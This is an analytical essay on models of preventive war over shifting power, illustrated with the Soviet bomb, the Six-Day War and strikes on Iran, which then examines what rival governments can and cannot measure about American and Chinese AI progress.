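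Bas and Coe apply the model to the Musket Wars in New Zealand. In the early nineteenth century, European traders sold muskets to Maori tribes on the northern coast, and these tribes began raiding others that had none. The fighting lasted almost 30 years and, by some estimates, reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe argue that the northern tribes attacked because they expected the traders to reach their rivals soon. This explains the hurry, but the two infer the motive from the situation rather than from anything the tribes' leaders said. A tribe that only wanted land and captives would also have used its advantage while it lasted.

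### When neither state has the weapon

War can also come before either state has the weapon, if one of them is much more likely to get it first. Suppose a state would win a war today with probability 0.6. That chance would rise to 0.9 if it alone had the weapon, fall to 0.2 if only its rival did, and be 0.5 if both did. In each period, the state has a 2 per cent chance of acquiring the weapon and its rival has a 30 per cent chance. On average, the state's chance of winning would then fall by about 11 percentage points over one period.

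If each side loses 0.05 per period from war, and δ is still 0.9, the state loses about 1.03 in future benefits from this shift. Peace could give it at most 0.45 more than war today, plus about 0.28 from avoiding a war later. Together these are less than the loss, so the state attacks. If its rival's chance were also 2 per cent, the expected shift would be close to zero and the state would have no reason to fight.

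A state deciding whether to fight now weighs the chance of a later war, which earlier models left out. In Fearon's model, power shifts only in the rival's favour, so the declining state has no reason to expect an attack later. When either state might get the weapon first, each has reason to fear that the other will get it and attack to protect its temporary monopoly. If such a war is likely anyway, a state has less to lose by fighting today.

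Uncertainty about timing can lead to war only if states have some idea of what is coming. Most new weapons change the balance of power only slightly, so a government that knows nothing about the next invention should expect a small shift. Bas and Coe conclude that the dangerous period comes after a few countries have shown what a weapon can do and before it has spread to the rest.

### How long to wait

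A programme usually becomes more likely to succeed as it advances, which makes attacking more attractive. Suppose that in the first example, where the threshold was one in six, the rival's chance of success starts at 2 per cent and rises by 3 percentage points each period. The declining state waits five periods and attacks in the sixth. By then, there is a 34 per cent chance that its rival already has the weapon.

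This gives the rising state a reason to hide its progress even when its programme is common knowledge. A rival that could follow every step would attack just before the last one. When progress is hidden, the rival has to spread its guesses over many years, so no single year seems urgent. Bas and Coe point out that this motive is missing from the models of Debs and Monteiro and of Baliga and Sjöström, in which a programme has only one chance to succeed.

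A simpler rule, not part of their model, illustrates what the decision depends on. Suppose the declining state would lose L if its rival's programme succeeded, and would lose C by launching a strike that ended the programme for good. The programme succeeds at a yearly rate h and ends on its own at a yearly rate a, perhaps because a new government cancels it. The state discounts future losses at a yearly rate r.

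Delaying the strike for a year saves roughly C × r, because a later cost counts for less, and C × a, because the strike may turn out to be unnecessary. It also risks an extra loss of L − C, with probability h, if the programme succeeds first. The state should strike when:

h(L − C) > C(r + a)

If L is 10, C is 4, and r and a are both 0.05, the threshold is 0.4/6, or about 6.7 per cent a year.

| Case | Yearly chance of success that justifies a strike |
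|---|---|
| L = 10, C = 4, r = a = 0.05 | 6.7% |
| The strike costs 2 instead of 4 | 2.5% |
| The strike costs 6 instead of 4 | 15% |
| The rival's success would cost 20 instead of 10 | 2.5% |
| The programme dies at 15% a year instead of 5% | 13.3% |

The rule advises a state to wait if analysts put a foreign programme's yearly chance of success at 6 per cent, but to attack if they put it at 7 per cent. That revision raises the chance that a surviving programme succeeds within five years only from 26 to 30 per cent, and no intelligence agency can measure a foreign programme that finely.

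An error this close to the threshold makes little difference to the declining state. A strike would bring a loss of 4, while never striking would bring an expected loss of about 4.1 at 7 per cent and 3.75 at 6 per cent. But for the target, the error makes the whole difference between peace and being attacked.

The rule assumes that the cost of striking stays the same. If the rival is moving its plants underground and the cost rises by 0.2 a year, waiting becomes less attractive and the threshold falls to 3.3 per cent. A state may then strike long before its rival is close to success, because striking will soon cost more.

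The rule also assumes that one strike is enough. Bas and Coe left limited strikes out of their model for simplicity, noting that a state might have to repeat them. Suppose each strike costs 1 and the state must strike again when the programme resumes. If each strike stops the programme for three years, the whole series costs the equivalent of about 3.9, slightly less than the permanent solution. If each stops it for two years, the series costs 5.5 and the threshold rises to about 12 per cent. If each stops it for only one year, the series costs the state more than the weapon would.

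### When no news arrives

The declining state has to estimate h from incomplete evidence. In Bas and Coe's later model, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), a nuclear programme must pass through two stages, and the declining state only occasionally learns which stage its rival has reached. Without an agreement to stop, the rival always continues, because the declining state would not reward it for holding back.

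Suppose the programme has a 30 per cent chance of completing the first stage in any year and a 10 per cent chance of completing the second, and could complete both in the same year. The yearly chance of a bomb is then 3 per cent from the first stage and 10 per cent from the second. With the 6.7 per cent threshold, the declining state would wait if it knew the programme was in the first stage and strike if it knew the programme was in the second. The longer it hears nothing, the more it suspects that the programme has reached the second stage.

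| Years without news | Probability that the programme is in the second stage | Chance of a bomb in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 28% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 47% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 60% | 7.2% |

After three years without an alarming signal, the state attacks. There is a 40 per cent chance that the programme is still in the first stage, in which case the state could safely have waited. Bas and Coe call this a mistaken war, but "premature" is a clearer word because it distinguishes this case from a preventive war against a state that wasn't arming. There is also about a 14 per cent chance that a programme will have produced a bomb during the three years of waiting.

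This example slightly overstates the danger, because a state that expects to learn more soon has reason to wait longer than the simple rule implies. News that the programme is stuck in the first stage would bring the yearly chance back down to 3 per cent and end the crisis, though suspicion would then build again. Luck alone could therefore give two identical rivals very different histories, one ending in a surprise test and the other in a series of war scares.

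A lack of news about a bomb is less alarming when the second stage is easier than the first. If the chance of completing the second stage were 50 per cent a year, the estimated chance that the programme had reached it would never rise above about 43 per cent, because a programme that had got that far would probably have produced a bomb already.

Better monitoring makes premature wars less likely, but its effect on the spread of weapons depends on how patient the declining state is. If the state attacks only when it knows that the programme is in the second stage, raising its chance of learning the stage each year from 20 to 50 per cent cuts the programme's chance of eventually succeeding from about 36 to 18 per cent. If the state attacks after a single year without news, monitoring slightly raises the programme's chance of success, from 3 per cent with no monitoring to 4.6 per cent when the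 state learns the stage half the time. This is because most of what the state learns is reassuring, so it holds off attacking.

In Bas and Coe's simulations, an attacker generally struck a much faster programme so much sooner that the programme became less likely to succeed. Conversely, sabotage that delays a programme could make it more likely to succeed, by persuading a rival that it can wait.

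### The Soviet bomb

The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. Some American officials had seriously considered a preventive attack. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) describes the official forecasts, which suggested there was plenty of time before the Soviets had a bomb.

| Date of CIA forecast | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
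|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, and almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | The same, five days before the test |

According to War on the Rocks, General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, predicted that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, and President Harry Truman thought it never would. British intelligence came closer with a forecast of January 1951. According to the National Security Archive, CIA analysts repeated the 1953 date even after the Soviet test, in a paper written three days before Truman announced it.

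The analysts relied heavily on geology. The United States and Britain had bought up nearly all the known high-grade uranium ore, and prewar surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little of its own, but it was mining usable deposits in the Urals. In 1947, an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium of this purity was making uranium metal, and the quantity implied far more uranium than the analysts thought the Soviet Union had.

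The analysts trusted the geological evidence and concluded that the programme must be going badly. They also had a report that the highest Soviet authority was seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947 (Atomic Archive, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*). Even their worst case, which assumed that Soviet scientists would now match the American pace, gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. It made too little allowance for espionage, German expertise and the great advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. Steury observes that the forecasts became more precise and less accurate as the analysis went on.

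The forecast may explain why the United States didn't attack. As in the earlier example, let a rival's bomb cost 10, and let r and a both be 0.05. If American leaders put the yearly chance of a Soviet bomb at 1 per cent, an attack would have been worthwhile only if it cost less than 0.9. If they had put it at 30 per cent, they would have accepted a cost of up to 7.5. On this account, the United States was putting off a costly war until the danger was closer, and the Soviet Union was lucky to get the bomb before then.

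Many historians, as well as Debs and Monteiro, give more weight to how difficult and damaging the war itself would have been. The United States had sent most of its troops home, had few bombs and didn't know exactly where the Soviet nuclear plants were. The Soviet army could also have retaliated in Western Europe. Others emphasise moral objections. The historian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war was widespread after 1945 but conflicted with a powerful American ideal of never striking first, so leaders who advocated it were often cryptic.

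Bas and Coe reply that the United States could have reduced the cost by rearming. Its large build-up after the Soviet test took only about two years, and it could have done the same from 1946 to 1948. They think American leaders saw no need to because a Soviet bomb still seemed years away. Bas and Coe concede that they can't tell from their model whether the high cost was enough to prevent an attack or whether the forecast of a distant Soviet bomb was also necessary. The historian Michael Gordin, whom they cite, thought that the lack of military preparation mattered most but that the forecast also discouraged an attack.

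The forecast probably explains the lack of preparation better than the lack of an attack. A government waiting for the right moment to strike would presumably have watched the Soviet programme closely. But Steury found that none of the roughly 80 full estimates the CIA's analytical office wrote between 1946 and 1949 dealt specifically with the Soviet bomb, although the office issued shorter reports on it. The CIA focused mostly on broader questions, such as whether the Soviet Union would attack the West. This suggests that few people in Washington treated the forecast as a deadline for war.

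Soviet leaders behaved much as the model would predict. They hid their progress, and by one account delayed the first test until they had enough material for additional bombs. Once Truman had announced the test, secrecy no longer protected them, so they tried to give the impression that they had had the bomb since 1947. The discovery also encouraged the military build-up they had hoped to avoid. It was one of the reasons for NSC 68, an April 1950 report by American officials that called for massive military spending.

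### The Six-Day War

In June 1967, Israel defeated Egypt, Syria and Jordan in six days. Bas and Coe use the war as an example of the danger that arises before either side has a new weapon. Israel and Egypt both had nuclear programmes, but Israel was much closer to building a weapon. The expected shift in power therefore favoured Israel, which gave Egypt a reason to attack the Israeli reactor at Dimona.

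In the model the declining state strikes first, but here Israel, the rising state, did. The explanation therefore works only if Israel believed that Egypt was about to attack Dimona and destroyed the Egyptian air force to prevent it. Israel's strike would then have been preemptive, and only the attack it feared would have been preventive.

There is good evidence for the Israeli fear. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Was the Six Day War fought in part over Israel's nuclear program?*, Prime Minister Levi Eshkol told a parliamentary committee on 26 May 1967 about Egyptian reconnaissance flights over Dimona. The Wilson Center's *The 1967 Six Day War* notes that Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli chief of staff, mentioned the threat to Dimona only three times, and in passing, in his long secret testimony of 1969. Yet Israeli documents from the crisis discuss his concern at length. The testimony greatly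 understates that concern, probably because the reactor was a taboo subject.

It is less clear that Egypt meant to prevent an Israeli bomb. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts Egypt among the countries that had plans to destroy a nuclear plant, possibly with Soviet help. But armies plan many attacks that their governments do not intend to make. Historians also dispute the claim that the Soviet Union stirred up the crisis to stop Israel's nuclear programme. Egypt's troop movements into Sinai and its closure of the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships would have alarmed Israel even if it had no reactor to protect.

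Israel may also have come closer to having a bomb than the example assumes. The historian Avner Cohen argues that Israel hurriedly tried to assemble one or two nuclear devices during the crisis (his article is in a special section of the *Nonproliferation Review*, introduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New Research Examines the Nuclear Dimensions of the 1967 Middle East War*, 2019). According to Laron's *The Six Day War and the Nuclear Coup that Never Was* (2017), a small group of officials, scientists and officers prepared for the devices' use, while Eshkol had resisted an open nuclear strategy.

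Michael Oren, a historian of the war and at the time an Israeli deputy minister, rejected such claims, and the Jordan Times quotes him as saying that the many thousands of recently declassified documents contain no hint of them. That absence is weaker evidence than it seems, because Israeli officials carefully avoided the subject. Cohen himself doubted that the government seriously considered using a device. His case concerns Israel's preparations and would not show that Egypt started the crisis because of Dimona. The nuclear programme plausibly made Israel more afraid of waiting, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the main cause of the war.

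### How often states attack nuclear programmes

Fuhrmann counted more than a dozen attacks between 1941 and the early 2010s on the nuclear plants or materials of countries without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. British commandos and Allied bombers attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi plants in 1991. Outside such wars, Israel destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007.

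Governments have considered attacks more often than they have carried them out. In the 1980s, Indira Gandhi approved an Indian strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant, but her government called it off at the last minute. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant. Counting only the strikes that happened would therefore make preventive war seem less likely than it was.

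Bas and Coe tested whether states wait to attack a nuclear programme until it seems close to success, using American intelligence estimates and excluding cases where the two countries were already at war. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* reports that the likelihood of an attack was about 6 per cent when a programme seemed less than four years from success and 1.9 per cent when it seemed further away. Governments were also more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider attacking when success seemed less than four years away. This supports the model, although even most programmes that seemed close to success were not attacked. Causation could also run partly the other way, since a government thinking about attacking may look harder for signs of progress.

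The two Israeli raids fit the waiting argument poorly, because Israel struck long before Iraq or Syria was close to a bomb. Bas and Coe classified both programmes as still in the first stage, since neither country had finished building the reactor it needed. The growing difficulty of a strike explains the raids better. Each country depended on one vulnerable reactor, and a more developed programme would have been much harder to destroy.

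The Syrian case also shows that the decision to attack doesn't depend only on estimates of timing. In 2007 Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. He declined because he expected "severe blowback", and Israel then bombed it itself. Israel had more to fear from a Syrian bomb than the United States did. Fuhrmann finds that attacks are more likely when the two countries have a history of violent conflict and when the target is an authoritarian state.

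Forecasts of nuclear programmes have been wrong in both directions. American analysts expected the Soviet bomb about four years later than it came, and in 1972, two years before India's first test, the State Department saw no Indian plans for a bomb. American analysts also expected an Iraqi bomb that never came. Bas and Coe report that from 2003 to early 2005 the United States and Israel seem to have thought Iran was within four years of a bomb, until new developments led the United States to push the date back to at least 2010. Iran still had no bomb in 2025. Because the errors run in both directions, a government can't correct its forecasts by moving every date earlier or every date later.

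### Iran

On 13 June 2025, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear plants, military bases and scientists' homes. The United States joined on 22 June, striking three nuclear sites. Officials gave very different estimates of how soon Iran could build a nuclear weapon. In March, the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told the Senate that Iran was not building one and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. On the first day of the attack, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could produce a weapon within a year or within a few months. President Donald Trump said Gabbard was wrong, and his press secretary said Iran could finish a weapon within a couple of weeks of deciding to build one. American intelligence analysts reportedly thought Iran was up to three years from being able to deliver a weapon to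 a target.

These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because the officials were talking about different things. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. Within weeks, it could have enriched this to the 90 per cent normally used in weapons. Building a crude device would have taken longer, and building a warhead that fitted on a missile longer still. Gabbard's statement was about a political decision, and nobody could predict the timing of that from the number of centrifuges Iran had.

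The waiting rule uses a single yearly chance of success, which depends on both the decision to build a bomb and the technical work. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that Iran's leader will order a bomb, the yearly chance of success can't be much above 5 per cent, however short the work would be. With the numbers used earlier, a state should wait at 5 per cent and strike at 10 per cent. Shortening the technical work still matters because it leaves a rival less time to discover the order and respond. Israel could therefore accept the American view that Iran had made no decision and still conclude that waiting was too dangerous, especially while Iran's air defences were weak and a strike was unusually easy.

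The strikes did not show who had been right. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said during the fighting that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. That did not rule out a secret effort, or a decision to build a weapon the following year. The strikes made the programme smaller but also harder to observe, because Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency and inspectors could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was.

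American officials also disagreed about how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program. An early military intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, the Pentagon later said one to two years, and the CIA director said Iran would need years to rebuild key plants. In the example of repeated strikes, the difference between one year and three was enough to decide whether striking was worthwhile. In February 2026, about eight months after the first strikes, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and began a much larger war.

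## What rival governments can and cannot see of AI progress

Inspectors in Iran could weigh the uranium, though they couldn't tell what the country's leaders would do with it. A government tracking a rival's progress in AI has no comparable quantity to measure. American and Chinese companies build the most capable AI models, which are trained programs that write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Each government wants to know the size of the AI lead, meaning how far one country's best systems are ahead of the other's, in months or capability.

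### What outsiders can count

Companies train AI models on many thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that need large power supplies and cooling plants. Satellites can photograph these data centres, and analysts can estimate from the cooling equipment and power lines how many chips each one could run. Few firms can make the most advanced chips, so governments can also track who buys them, although smuggling and computing time rented abroad make the count less reliable.

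These are measures of effort, and the same effort can produce very different results. The research group Epoch AI estimates the training compute of many models (the number of arithmetic operations used to train them) and rates their general capability on a single scale. By its estimates, the American company xAI used nearly 90 times as much compute to train Grok 3 as the Chinese company DeepSeek used for R1, a model from the same winter. But R1 scored slightly higher, at 139.3 to Grok 3's 138.7, partly because DeepSeek had trained it to reason through a problem before answering. An analyst who knew only the amount of compute would have expected Grok 3 to be far ahead.

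Once a company releases a model, foreign governments can test it themselves. This is easiest with an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the numbers that make it up and anyone can run a copy. In July 2026, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced an open-weight model called Kimi K3, and within days the British and American governments' testing institutes had examined its hacking skills. One test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

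Moonshot's own results gave a different impression. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) reviewed the 35 tests the company published. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, from the American company Anthropic, on 30 of them. But none covered hacking, biology or chemistry, and none seriously tested mathematics. Developers choose which results to publish, so a foreign government learns more from tests it runs itself.

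### What stays inside the companies

Satellites cannot photograph a new training method, which can fit on a page, or a finished model that a company keeps to itself. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two American companies. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies did that, a rival government that judged American progress by public releases would think that progress had stopped just when it might be speeding up.

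Companies sometimes reveal such models by describing them or publishing their results. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff were heavily using "Model 2", which it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Later, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Foreign governments could infer from this that the model was extremely good at mathematics, but not how well it would plan a military campaign.

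Military use is even harder to observe. Early in 2026, the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Other countries could read about the deal, but not about how American officers then used the models.

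### How far AI speeds up AI research

AI models now do part of the work of building better models. If this makes research much faster, a small lead could grow quickly, so a rival has good reason to want to measure it. The best evidence probably comes from METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models. From August to October 2026, its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

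METR concluded that, on tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement was a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that other analyses of the same tests gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

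METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers move faster. A rival government can therefore read METR's conclusion but cannot check much of the evidence behind it. Even the people who saw everything were unsure, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

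Someone who looked only at public models could easily have missed the acceleration in AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that those models are consistent with progress having jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out that explanation.

Anthropic's public statements were also more reassuring than its private ones. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, it put the central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and the difference between that and 2 is trivial. But the public could not see that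 Anthropic was unsure whether the speedup had reached 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

An analyst without inside access can still try to estimate AI progress from limited information. Anthropic had disclosed that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred from this figure that coding tools alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the inference, which assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. A foreign intelligence service would face the same difficulty and know less about how the company works.

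### The withheld cryptographic findings

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They do not name the algorithms in the statement, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

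This is alarming to a rival government but gives it almost no useful information. It now knows that American models can find flaws that human cryptographers missed, but not whether those flaws expose its own messages. Without the dates, it can't tell how long American agencies have known about them, or how far the unreleased models had advanced by then. Nothing in the statement suggests that the agencies used the findings against anyone, but a suspicious rival couldn't rule it out.

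Official notices did little to clarify the threat. On 2 December, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat", while a joint notice from the agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the conflicting warnings unsettled markets for a week.

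The secret may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that a third with equally strong models could do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that American labs are not the only ones doing such research. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027.

### What spies might add

If a spy stole a model's weights, a rival government with enough chips could run and test the model. The rival would learn how far behind it was and also close much of the gap. Internal test scores would be easier to steal and would also show the size of the leader's advantage, but they wouldn't help the rival catch up. A foreign intelligence service could also learn from insiders, since if two dozen of them will talk to a reporter, it can presumably find one who will talk to it.

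But even complete access leaves much doubt. After 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's permission, METR still thought the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and a spy would have less time and nobody to explain the data. Stolen test scores also go out of date quickly when companies produce a better model every few months. Even good intelligence helps only if analysts believe it. In 1947, the CIA had an informant's report of the calcium shipments from Bitterfeld but trusted its geologists instead.

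Espionage also creates uncertainty for the side that holds the secrets. The United States cannot be sure what China has learned, so it doesn't know which Chinese beliefs about the AI lead need correcting.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

Some published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI compare test scores and give a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 per cent in April 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous 12 months, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure had been lower six months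 before.

Other estimates measure the gap in months. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's scale, with a range of four to 14 months. For Kimi K3, scaling01 got very different estimates of the lag from two indexes.

| Measure | Date | Chinese models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index | April 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% |
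| Artificial Analysis index, looking back | July 2026 | About 1.5 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, looking back | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, looking forward | July 2026 | About 8.6 to 8.8 months |

The choice of tests explains much of the difference between the two indexes. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gives 58 per cent of the weight in its index to short coding problems and tasks in which a model acts on its own. Kimi K3 is very good at these. Epoch's index treats each test like an exam question of known difficulty and finds the level of ability that best accounts for all of a model's scores. Kimi K3 does worse on Epoch's index, partly because it scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model on a set of very hard mathematics problems.

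The estimates also measure different things. Some measure how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now, while others forecast how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. The forecasts in the table are for catching up with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company gave to a limited group of users in April 2026.

Companies' delays in releasing models distort both kinds of estimate, and outsiders don't know how long the delays are. Anthropic's employees had some version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch. If American companies hold a model back for four months and Chinese companies for one, a Chinese model released six months after an American one was finished nine months after it.

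Percentage scores can also understate the difference between two models, because they cannot exceed 100. If one model scores 96 and another scores 93, the gap looks small, but the second makes nearly twice as many mistakes. As both models approach 100, the gap in scores shrinks even if the difference on harder problems doesn't.

Measuring a gap in months can also mislead, because a follower that stays the same number of points behind appears to be catching up when the leaders speed up. Epoch AI found that the best models gained about 14 points a year on its scale after September 2024, a rate at which an 8-point gap equals almost seven months. In May 2026, however, it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones since January by an average of 8 points but only four months. This suggests that the leaders had begun to move faster, gaining in four months what used to take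 them almost seven.

The newest reports also differ. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) said that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months. A week later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gave a lag of 93 days on one index, while the same model was 11 or 12 points behind the top closed models on the Artificial Analysis index. The order has reversed since July, when the Artificial Analysis index was the more favorable of the two indexes that scaling01 compared.

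### DeepSeek and the dispute over distillation

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model. The company had been almost unknown, and its sudden fame wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*). Investors had believed that American companies were safely ahead and that export controls on chips would keep them there. R1 cast doubt on both beliefs, especially because it had needed so little compute.

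On Epoch's scale, R1 scored between two OpenAI models released four months and one month earlier, an unusually small gap. But OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, in December 2024 and didn't release it until April 2025, so comparing released models made the gap look smaller than it was. By December 2025, DeepSeek's newest model had only reached a score that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had achieved eight months earlier. The shock was a reasonable response to new evidence, but DeepSeek had not caught up for good.

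Something similar happened with Kimi K3, which took Silicon Valley by surprise (Associated Press, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026). Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) reported that analysts thought the model might cut the gap to "weeks". The British and American hacking tests, published three days later, suggested that the gap was larger.

How long Chinese companies can keep up depends partly on how they got this far. They may have relied on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs or on the stronger model's judgments of its answers. Anthropic says it has repeatedly found Chinese labs attempting this with its models on a large scale. If distillation explains most of China's recent progress, Chinese models can follow American ones closely but cannot overtake them, and would fall behind if their developers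 lost access to the American models. A crackdown would do little to slow them if distillation explains only a little of that progress.

Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much of their progress comes from distillation, or training on the outputs of American models, and the American companies that complain of it would benefit from rules against it. scaling01 noticed that Chinese labs had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025. Distillation could explain this, but the same pattern would appear if catching up is easier than leading, or if the Chinese companies train their models with well-known tests in mind. A rival can't distil a model it can't use, so keeping a model internal both hides the American lead and helps to preserve it.

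### How errors grow

Two governments that agree the AI lead is exactly six months may still disagree about how much more capable the leader is. The leader is twice as capable as the follower if capability doubles every six months, but four times as capable if it doubles every three. A lead of L months with a doubling time of D months makes the leader 2^(L/D) times as capable, so errors in L and D compound.

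| AI lead | Doubling every 6 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 9 months | 2.8 | 4.8 | 8.0 |

If a government knows only that the lead is between three and nine months and that capability doubles every three to six months, the leader could be anywhere from 1.4 to 8 times as capable as its rival. These ranges are realistic. The estimates for Kimi K3 run from about 1.5 to almost nine months, and scaling01 puts the doubling time for software engineering at roughly four months, with capability defined as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. A different definition would give a different doubling time.

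The errors are worse if only the leader is speeding up. Suppose the leader begins twice as capable as the follower and both double their capability every six months, so the leader stays twice as capable. Then AI begins to do much of the leader's research, and the leader's doubling time falls to three months. After a year, the leader has improved sixteenfold and the follower fourfold, which makes the leader eight times as capable. An observer who missed the change would still believe the leader was only twice as capable.

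At that point, the follower has the capability the leader had nine months earlier, but at its own pace it would need 18 months to reach the leader's current level. A newspaper could correctly report either figure as "the gap".

### From capability to military power

Nobody can reliably estimate a state's chance of winning a war from the capability of its AI models. A simple formula shows how much this matters. If two states are equal except that one has AI f times as capable as the other's, the weaker state's chance of winning a war between them is 1/(1 + f^m), where m measures how strongly AI affects the outcome. If m is 0, AI makes no difference and the chance is one half.

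| AI lead (f) | AI matters a little (m = 0.25) | A lot (m = 1) | Enormously (m = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

If m is 1, a government that mistakes a fourfold lead for a twofold one misjudges the weaker state's chance by 13 percentage points. If it knows the lead is fourfold but doesn't know m, that chance could be anywhere from 6% to 41%. The formula is only an illustration, but it suggests that a government that knew the AI lead exactly would still lack more than half of what it needs to know.

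The value of m could be small or large. Armies take years to buy new equipment and retrain, and the Stanford index found that robots succeeded only 12 per cent of the time in a real-world test. The number of chips matters as well as the quality of the model, because a state with more chips can run more copies at once. But a model that breaks an enemy's codes could be very valuable within days, at least until the enemy changes them.

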